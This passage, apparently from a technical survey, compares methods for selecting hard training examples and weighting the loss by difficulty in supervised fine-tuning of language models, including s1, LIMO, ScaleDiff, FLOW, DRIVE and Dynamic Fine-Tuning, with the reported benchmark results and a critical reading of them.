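2. Removing every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve left 24,496.
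3. To pick the final set, they repeatedly chose a subject area at random and then a question within it, favouring those with long reasoning.

The final set has 1,000 questions, of which 384 came from trusted sources without passing through the difficulty filter. Using two models in the second stage filters out easy questions that one model happens to get wrong. If each model solves a question 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both get it wrong only 1% of the time.

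After fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 50.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 H100 GPU-hours instead of 7. The 95% interval for the difference between the full and selected sets runs from −13.3 to +20 points, so the test is too small to show which is better.

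Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test the model-based difficulty filter alone. For their difficulty-only comparison, they trained a model on the 1,000 examples with the longest reasoning. It did well on graduate-level science questions but worse overall than the model trained on the selected set. The filter also keeps questions with wrong reference solutions. By the project's own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in the final set are correct.

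Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, applied an even stricter filter to tens of millions of problems. They first removed those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept only problems that stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, usually failed. After balancing the subjects, they had 817 problems, and they chose solutions with clear structure and frequent checks. Fine-tuning on this set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%.

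They also compared three sets of 500 problems with answers by DeepSeek-R1. One set came from the two easiest MATH levels, one from the three hardest, and one from past AIME competitions. The model trained on AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16-point improvement from the choice of problems alone. Some of this gain may come from training on the same kind of problem as the test. The result on MATH500, a 500-question test drawn from MATH, is more convincing, because the AIME-trained model scored 91.2% and beat both models trained on MATH problems. However, hard problems have longer answers, so 500 of them contain more training text.

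The results of training on a set this small depend heavily on what the model has already learned. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 after Ye and colleagues trained it on the same 817 examples. Weaker models gained most in DART-Math, but that set kept every question and supplied hundreds of thousands of answers, from which a weaker model could learn the mathematics itself. LIMO's examples mostly teach a model to reason at length with mathematics it has already learned.

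Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleDiff*, ran a larger comparison with sets of equal size. They sorted 558,000 maths problems using AdaptThink, a model trained to skip its reasoning when it can answer just as accurately without it. Its first token reveals whether it will reason, so the test takes a single pass through the model per problem. AdaptThink marked 192,000 problems as hard. Pei and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on different subsets:

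| Training set | Examples | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 192,000 | 45.1% |
| All easy problems | 366,000 | 48.9% |
| Random problems | 192,000 | 53.3% |
| Hard problems | 192,000 | 56.6% |
| Everything | 558,000 | 59.2% |

(Plain means of the five listed scores are 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than these averages, but the sets rank in the same order.) With the number of examples fixed, hard problems are clearly better than random ones, though their longer solutions again add training text. The full set still gives the best average. Adding the 366,000 easy problems to the hard ones raised the average by 2.6 points but almost tripled the number of training examples.

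### Where developers draw the line in 2026

Several technical reports from 2026 describe difficulty filters for SFT, and they differ most in how they treat questions that the model never solves. The simplest filters remove only easy questions. The *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding every question on which Qwen3-8B's answer matched an existing label from an older rule-based system, which cut a million questions to 490,000. The stated reason is that easy questions contribute little to the gradient, which is expected under the SFT loss when the model already assigns the answer a high probability. But the filter also tends to keep wrongly labelled questions. If it keeps nearly all of them but only half the data overall, their share roughly doubles.

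*From Weeks to Hours*, a method for generating SFT data, also adjusts the shares of whole sources, such as olympiads or school exams. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the model's loss as its measure of difficulty. The method splits each source into an easier and a harder cluster, discards the easier one, and divides the budget of $N$ examples among the sources:

$$N_s = N\,\frac{e^{\bar d_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\bar d_r}}$$

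Here $\bar d_s$ is the average difficulty of the problems left in source $s$. Two sources with average difficulties of 1.0 and 1.2 get 45% and 55% of the examples. If the second source's average is 2.0 instead, it gets 73%.

Other filters limit both easy and hard questions. *Vela* (2026), which trains models on tasks derived from user behaviour, has Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answer each task four times with its reasoning switched off, and keeps tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. It then adds a new answer, written with reasoning switched on, to the training set only if that answer scores above the earlier average. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates difficulty, with thresholds to remove questions beyond the model's current ability and balanced sampling to keep elementary ones from dominating. The developers also manually inspect the reasoning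 in answers to very hard questions.

An earlier and larger example comes from Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDistill*. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer about 3.34 million questions four times each, and dropped those with no acceptable answer. From the rest, they mostly kept questions with a high coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their mean. They present this as a measure of how unstable the model's performance is. For scores that are simply right or wrong, however, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the mean is $p$, so the coefficient is

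$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This value always falls as the pass rate rises, from 1.73 for one correct answer out of four to 1 for two, 0.58 for three and 0 for four. The method is therefore equivalent to a pass-rate threshold unless answers get partial scores.

*SWE-Master* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, tests a two-sided filter that excludes tasks the sampler always solved or never solved. Compared with choosing at random from all successful attempts, the filter raised the share of test tasks that the trained agent resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%. Tasks that the sampler never solved supply no training data in either case, so the improvement must come from dropping the tasks it always solved.

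*iCoder-27B* (2026), by contrast, concentrates on tasks that two-sided filters discard as too hard. An AI agent that ran much of the development selected tasks that Qwen3.6-27B failed in all four attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved in at least one of four. The stronger model's successful attempts became the training answers. The aim was to give Qwen3.6-27B a small amount of training in reasoning before reinforcement learning. Four failures are weak evidence that a task is beyond a model, but requiring another model to solve the task removes many impossible ones that a filter based only on the trained model's failures would keep.

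The source of the answers explains part of this disagreement, since a stronger teacher can answer questions that the trained model never solves. NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also concentrates on difficult material. It describes building fine-tuning data from 15,879 proof problems, chosen using earlier pass rates, for an extensively trained model with 550 billion parameters.

### Writing new hard questions

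Filtering can only choose from existing questions, and few of them are hard enough for strong models. Pei and colleagues therefore trained a model to write new hard ones. They took the 192,000 problems that AdaptThink had marked as hard, removed the solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base to reproduce the problem text. The resulting generator, DiffGen-8B, needs no example or topic. It writes a new problem when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. AdaptThink classed about 88% of its output as hard.

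Qwen3-8B then wrote one solution to each problem. The researchers removed solutions that were repetitive or lacked a clear final answer. They also removed problems on which the model they planned to train gave the same answer as Qwen3-8B. These filters discarded about 43% of the examples and left 1.15 million. Adding these to the original 558,000 raised the trained model's average from 59.2% to 65.9%, close to Qwen3-8B's 68.9%.

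The larger training set accounts for part of that rise, so Pei and colleagues also compared sets of 192,000 generated examples each. The full method averaged 58.4%, which fell to 55.3% without the filters. It fell further, to 50.4%, when the generator was also trained on problems of every difficulty rather than hard ones. Training the generator on hard problems thus added about five points, compared with about three from the filters.

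Adding more generated problems kept improving results on AIME 2024 and 2025, even when there were twice as many generated problems as original ones. It did not improve results on the easier MATH500, where the model trained on the original data already scored 94.6%.

Generated problems have no answer key. Pei and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the problems are solvable, and accepted that some of the solutions may be wrong. Their last filter may even raise the share of errors, because it keeps problems on which the two models' answers differ. This happens when Qwen3-8B solves a problem that the weaker model cannot, but also when Qwen3-8B makes a mistake that the weaker model avoids.

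Upstage's developers use a similar generator for a broader range of subjects. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, its first version produced mostly trivial questions. The developers scored its output with their difficulty classifier and repeatedly retrained the generator to produce harder questions.

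## Weighting the loss by difficulty

A developer can also leave the training set unchanged and multiply each example's loss by a number. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the SFT loss of example $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Equal weights give ordinary SFT. Weighting doesn't require generating new answers, so a developer who already has a difficulty score can emphasise hard examples with almost no extra work.

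### A weight of 3 and three copies

In expectation, giving an example a weight of 3 acts like including three copies of it. Adding two copies of an example to a set of $N$ gives $N+2$ entries, so a random draw picks that example with probability $3/(N+2)$. If the example instead has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, a draw picks it with probability $1/N$ and the weight triples its gradient, for an expected contribution of $3/N$ times the gradient. Dividing by the average weight, $(N+2)/N$, makes that factor $3/(N+2)$ again.

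Individual training steps still differ. A weight of 3 triples an example's gradient once, while three copies contribute ordinary gradients at different times, and the later ones are usually smaller because the model has already learned from the first. The tripled gradient makes training noisier, and gradient clipping may undo part of the increase. Training on three copies takes three times as much computation as training on one weighted example.

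The extra answers in DART-Math added new training text, whereas copying existing answers or increasing their weight does not. Weighting also has no effect on a question that has no accepted answer.

The effect of weighting can fade during long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested classifiers with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After enough epochs, most ratios gave the same results as no weighting, although a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this theoretically for models that can separate their training data. Intuitively, once a model fits every example almost perfectly, little loss remains for the weights to multiply. SFT often lasts only one to three epochs, which leaves less time for this to happen.

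An example weight multiplies the loss of every token in an answer by the same number. Token weights vary within the answer, so they can emphasise one difficult step and leave the routine algebra around it alone. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, combines the two in a single objective. With $v_{i,t}$ as the weight of token $t$ in answer $i$, the loss before normalisation is

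$$-\sum_i w_i\sum_t v_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$$

### Tilting towards high or low loss

Distributionally robust optimisation offers a principled reason to favour hard examples. It minimises the loss under the worst possible choice of weights, with a penalty that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\;-\;\tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

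Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to a constant gives $\log w_i=\ell_i/\tau+\text{constant}$, so the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. This is the exponential tilt towards high loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls its strength and is unrelated to the sampling temperature.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, reverse the sign of the exponent. Their method, FLOW, weights each example by $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$, so easier examples get more weight. If two examples have average losses per token of 0.2 and 2.0, then at temperature 1 the tilt towards high loss gives the harder one $e^{2.0}/(e^{0.2}+e^{2.0})$, or about 86% of the weight, while FLOW gives it about 14%.

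| Temperature | Hard example's share, tilt towards high loss | Hard example's share, tilt towards low loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |

At a low temperature, the first tilt trains almost entirely on the hardest examples, including any with faulty answers.

FLOW is meant to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on a new task. An example that the pretrained model already predicts well should move the parameters only slightly. Sanyal and colleagues compute the weights once, from the pretrained model's losses, and set the temperature to the median loss. The robust weights, by contrast, change with the model's current losses.

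They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples and compared the weighting with ordinary fine-tuning and with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs.

| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
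| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Parameter penalty | 62.9 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 |

FLOW scored 0.8 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K but preserved an average of 5.4 points on the other three tests. Most of that average comes from MBPP, where FLOW preserved 10 of the 11.6 points that ordinary fine-tuning lost. The parameter penalty did nearly as well, preserving an average of 4.3 points while scoring 0.5 points lower on GSM8K.

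Another group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison on three models in *DRIVE* and found a larger loss on the new task. FLOW scored 3.0 to 4.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, but it again preserved earlier abilities better, by 5.0 to 7.5 points. The evidence that FLOW protects earlier abilities therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it barely reduces performance on the new task.

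DRIVE itself combines the two tilts. Apart from a further term that favours examples unlike the others, its weights are

$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta_{\text{pre}})+(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained parameters and $\theta$ the current ones. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives Sanyal and colleagues' weights, and $\lambda=0$ gives the robust ones. By default, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the emphasis moves from easy examples to hard ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on MetaMathQA:

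| Weighting | GSM8K | Average on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.9 | 49.5 |
| DRIVE, high-loss tilt only ($\lambda=0$) | 79.8 | 52.2 |
| DRIVE, low-loss tilt only ($\lambda=1$) | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| DRIVE, $\lambda$ falling from 1 to 0 | 77.0 | 57.5 |

Of the two pure tilts, the high-loss one scores 6.6 points higher on the new task and 6.2 points lower on earlier abilities. The two runs differ only in $\lambda$, so the trade-off is clear. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less clear, because all three DRIVE runs also include the term for unusual examples. Removing that term from the full method lowered the GSM8K score by 2.3 points and the score on earlier abilities by 1.3. The term may therefore explain why even the high-loss tilt forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

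### Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning

Both tilts depend on the loss on a reference answer, which can be high just because the wording is unusual. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, use the pass rate instead and measure it during training. For each question $q$ in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, the current model writes $K$ answers and a checker marks them. The program then trains on a reference answer $o^*$ from a stronger model, with a smaller weight if the model already solves the question:

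$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(q,o^*)\in\mathcal{B}}\big(1-\hat p(q)\big)\,\log p_\theta(o^*\mid q),\qquad \hat p(q)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\hat o_k)$$

Here $R(\hat o_k)$ is 1 if sampled answer $\hat o_k$ is correct and 0 if not. Wen and colleagues use $K=2$, so each weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. The model never trains on the sampled answers, which only set the weight.

The factor $1-\hat p$ comes from reinforcement learning, where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that question. For a correct answer, the advantage is $1-p$. Wen and colleagues keep this factor but replace the model's own correct answers with the reference answer. They describe the result as a heuristic rather than an exact reinforcement-learning gradient.

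Two samples give a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the weight is right on average, but a quarter of the time both samples are correct and the weight is zero. Taking four or eight samples barely improved the results for the smallest model.

The training set contained 10,000 multiple-choice maths questions with reasoning generated by Qwen3-235B. The table compares the method, OSW-FT, with ordinary SFT and with GRPO, which used eight samples per question. GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question version of GPQA.

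| Base model | MATH-500: SFT | OSW-FT | GRPO | GPQA-Diamond: SFT | OSW-FT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 27.3 | 32.3 | 30.3 |

OSW-FT matched or beat ordinary SFT in every column, while GRPO did better on the two smaller models and worse on the largest. Several of the margins reflect only a small number of questions. The 4B model's lead over SFT on GPQA-Diamond is ten questions, and its rise in pass@16 on AIME 2024, from 26.7% to 36.7%, is three of the 30 problems.

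Part of the benefit could come from training less, because the weights are never above 1. The 1.7B model scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT lowered that score, and OSW-FT mostly avoided the drop. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation on the 0.6B model by assigning random weights with the same average. Accuracy was 21.4% on MATH-500 and 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 24.0% and 20.7% for real weights from four samples. This counts against the explanation for the 0.6B model, but they did not report this control for the 1.7B model, where SFT did the clearest damage.

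The method needs good reference answers and a checker that can mark an answer right or wrong. It also helps less as the model improves. The loss weights for the 4B model fell quickly towards zero as it mastered the training questions.

### Token weights: focal loss and Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Ordinary SFT already gives more weight to unlikely tokens, because the loss gradient on a target token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Multiplying the token's loss by a weight $v$ changes this to $v(1-p)$.

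Focal loss comes from computer vision, where it keeps large numbers of easy examples from dominating training. It weights each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, often with $\gamma=2$. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), introduced by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies the loss by $p$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") tells the program to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) puts SFT, focal loss and DFT into one formula in which only the weight differs. With constant weights, the pushes are:

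| Probability of the target token | Ordinary SFT: $1-p$ | Focal: $(1-p)^2(1-p)$ | DFT: $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes the unlikely token nine times as hard as the likely one, the focal weight pushes it 729 times as hard, and DFT pushes both equally. DFT concentrates on tokens near 0.5 and almost ignores very unlikely ones. At $p=0.01$, its push is 0.0099, a hundredth of SFT's. (The original focal loss also differentiates through the weight, which raises its three values to about 0.003, 0.30 and 1.10.)

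Wu and colleagues derive DFT by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and is rewarded only for reproducing the reference answer exactly. To match the SFT gradient, the reward must be $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the reference answer. This reward is very large when the model rarely produces that answer, so DFT multiplies the gradient by $p$ to cancel it. They apply the correction to each token because the probability of a whole answer is too small to compute with reliably.

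The derivation makes SFT seem more unstable than it is. The factor $1/p$ applies to answers sampled from the model, but SFT doesn't sample any. Its gradient on a token's score has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues present the reinforcement-learning view only as a theoretical lens, so the case for DFT depends on its results.

On maths, those results are large. They trained five base models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of maths problems with written solutions, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

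| Base model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

SFT lowered the last model's AIME 2024 score from 6.7% to 2.5%, and DFT raised it to 8.6%.

### Where multiplying by the probability fails

DFT can work only where the model already gives the right tokens a reasonable probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Log Likelihood* using the loss $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. They measured a model's prior knowledge by the average probability it gave the training tokens before fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for maths, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for puzzles written in large letters built from text characters.

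| Task and model | SFT | DFT-like loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (average of five tests) | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B (average of ten tests) | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B (exact match) | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The DFT-like loss fails on the puzzles because it barely updates the model when nearly every target token has a probability around 0.01. Ordinary SFT also did better on instruction-following in languages with little training data. The DFT-like loss did better on programming and maths, and its advantage on maths grew as Qwen2.5 models increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

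Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on selected groups of tokens. The least likely tenth accounted for most of SFT's disadvantage. Even with the ordinary loss, training only on tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 raised the model's average from 17.0% to 32.0%, about the same as the DFT-like loss. Training on only the most likely tenth worked best. The model already predicts these tokens almost perfectly, so it can hardly learn much new mathematics from them, and the gain must come largely from making it more consistent in what it can already do.

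For example, suppose the training answers continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, and let $p$ be the model's probability of "so". SFT maximises $0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.6$. Training with the DFT-like loss maximises $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=1$. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the general result that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token.

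This sharpening could inflate DFT's advantage in the published tests. Wu and colleagues sampled their test answers at temperature 1, where a model often picks tokens other than the most probable one. If a solution has 200 tokens and one wrong token makes it fail, a model that picks each token correctly 99% of the time succeeds on 13% of attempts, while one that does so 99.9% of the time succeeds on 82%. A lower sampling temperature would sharpen the SFT model's token probabilities too, and probably narrow the gap.

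### Anchoring the weighted model

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT can drift far from the base model, and they added a penalty to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's, and is zero when the two are identical. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in DRIVE.

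LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% on three medical benchmarks before fine-tuning. Training on 10,000 medical questions raised this to 33.4% with SFT, lowered it to 29.2% with DFT, and raised it to 42.0% with the anchored version of DFT. SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0%, so the penalty alone cannot explain the improvement. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1% and the anchored version 40.0%, so anchoring helped more with the smaller dataset. In maths, where the base model was Qwen2.5-7B, anchoring added only about a point to DFT's score with 10,000 examples.

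The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the anchored loss to fine-tune GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, for work with software tools. The stated aim was to learn from a small curated dataset without damaging the original model.

### Hard tokens and the middle range

Focal loss has much less evidence behind it. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have recently tried it on language models but that it remains relatively overlooked. Li and colleagues' token experiments suggest it would do badly on maths, because it gives more weight to unlikely tokens, and training on those tokens hurt maths performance. It might help on tasks like the letter puzzles, where ordinary SFT won because it learns from unlikely tokens.

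A token with a low probability may be a reasoning step that the model needs to learn, or it may be noise. According to the survey on fine-tuning for reasoning, the two are hard to tell apart using probability or loss alone. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) adds that a weight of zero or more can change how strongly training pushes the model towards a token but can't push the model away from it, so at most it can remove the push towards a wrong token.

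Some methods therefore give the most weight to tokens of intermediate probability. TrimSFT, from *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, reduces the weight of tokens the model has mastered and of those to which it assigns very low probability. DFT's push also peaks at intermediate probabilities, but its weight rises steadily with $p$. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues describe such token weighting as an implicit selection by difficulty. DFT reduces the influence of answers full of unlikely tokens, so it works against any attempt to give hard examples more weight.

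### A direct comparison on LLaDA-8B

Mualem, Pastor-Pérez and colleagues (2026) compared several weightings under the same conditions in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting*. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in an answer instead of always predicting the next one. They trained it on the 1,000 examples from *s1*, and their method chose which tokens to reveal as context. One weighting, the hardness tilt, multiplied each example's loss by $e^{d/0.25}$, where $d$ is the average difficulty of its tokens. Another used capped weights, which favoured tokens that the revealed context had made easier to predict but that the model had not yet mastered, and limited each token's weight to 10.

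| Weighting | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 79.4 | 38.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 39.9 |
| Hardness tilt | 80.6 | 39.4 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| Token weights, capped | 80.4 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| Token weights, uncapped | 78.4 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 39.4 |

The average score was 0.7 points higher with the hardness tilt. Scores rose on three tests and fell on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each figure is an average over three training runs. In the main experiments on this model, the average usually varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs. With a spread of 0.6, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

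Capping the token weights made a larger difference. Without the cap, the score was 1.7 points lower and fell below that of uniform weighting. A separate comparison tested formulas for setting a token's priority. The formula that ranked the least likely tokens highest averaged 38.6%, while three that favoured intermediate probabilities averaged between 40.5% and 41.1%. The formulas also affected which tokens the method revealed, so the gap is not due to weighting alone.

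Choosing what to reveal had already raised the average from 36.8% to 39.9% with uniform weights, a larger gain than from any weighting added afterwards. The hardness tilt's effect is also hard to confirm because it is so small. With a spread of 0.6 points between runs, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.7 points would take about a dozen training runs of each method.

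## When hard examples help and when they do harm

Training on hard examples has produced large gains in some experiments, large losses in others, and almost no effect in still others. The size of the training set explains part of this variation. Whether the model can learn anything useful from the training answers seems to matter just as much.

### Conflicting results

The clearest gain comes from machine translation. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a glossary, a list of terms with prescribed translations. A glossary for Spanish software developers might keep "pull request" in English, where a general system could write "solicitud de extracción". They called an example hard if the previous release of their model, translating without the glossary, missed at least one prescribed term. The model can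 produce the prescribed terms in easy examples without the glossary, so these examples teach it little about using one.

Six training sets each contained 76,000 terminology examples and the same 682,000 examples of other translation tasks. Only the share of hard terminology examples varied. The table gives the percentage of prescribed terms that the trained model used correctly, averaged over translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian.

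| Share of hard examples | Average term accuracy | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7 | 70.5 |
| 25% | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 75% | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 89.9 | 86.2 |

Training on only hard examples instead of only easy ones added 11.2 points without reducing general translation quality. The terminology examples covered none of the three tested language directions and contained no Russian, so the model had learned to use a glossary rather than memorising particular terms.

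The smaller differences are less certain. The random sample and the 50% set had nearly the same share of hard examples, but their scores differ by 2.2 points. Each set had only one training run, so this gap may reflect variation between runs. The all-hard set's lead over the random sample is even smaller, at 1.3 points by Liao and Melero's calculation. Making a quarter of the examples hard already gave about 70% of the full gain.

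Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, found that training on hard examples seriously harmed models that process both images and text. They sampled eight answers to each training example and called it hard if all eight were wrong, easy if all were right, and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal-sized sets of each kind, using the dataset's own labels as training answers. The training images came from ImageNet, which consists of ordinary photographs. The out-of-distribution tests were ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong.

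| Training examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary photographs as much as training on medium ones did, but it lowered accuracy on artistic renderings by 14 points. On a second task, finding a described object in an image, training the same model on hard examples did much less harm: the three test scores changed by between −1.0 and +1.5 points.

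Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full classification training set. When Lu and colleagues removed the hard examples from both tasks' training sets, ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but the average over four out-of-distribution tests rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. (The paper prints 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the full sets averaged 59.5%. However, when they updated all the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model instead of a small add-on, GRPO scored higher on ImageNet-R than SFT on medium examples, 50.6% compared with 45.0%.

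Even a 5% share of hard examples lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.7 points. Hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this makes the model fit noisy or ambiguous patterns. An image that the model misclassifies all eight times may also have the wrong label.

Kordi and colleagues found that training helped most on test questions similar in difficulty to the training data, and that neither easy nor hard data helped across the whole range. They sorted the questions in six datasets by item response theory difficulty, divided each dataset into tenths, trained seven models on one tenth at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring tenths but poorly on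 the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions, barely changed scores.

These training sets were very small. Each was a tenth of a dataset, or about 76 to 1,200 questions, and the models went through it five times.

### The best difficulty rises with the amount of data

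In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues propose that the best difficulty depends on how much data there is. They first split three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference chain of thought and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
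|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | MATH-500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The pattern changed when they varied the amount of data. They took samples of several sizes from OpenR1-Math and removed either the longest or the shortest tenth of the examples. Removing the longest examples improved the result in small samples but worsened it in large ones, where removing the shortest examples helped instead.

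Their main experiment combined seven length ranges, used as a measure of difficulty, with eight training-set sizes from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on OpenMath for one epoch and averaged the scores on three maths tests. For a given number of examples, the score rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell. As the number of examples grew, the peak moved towards harder data, and easy data stopped helping sooner than hard data did. The larger model benefited from a wider range of difficulty.

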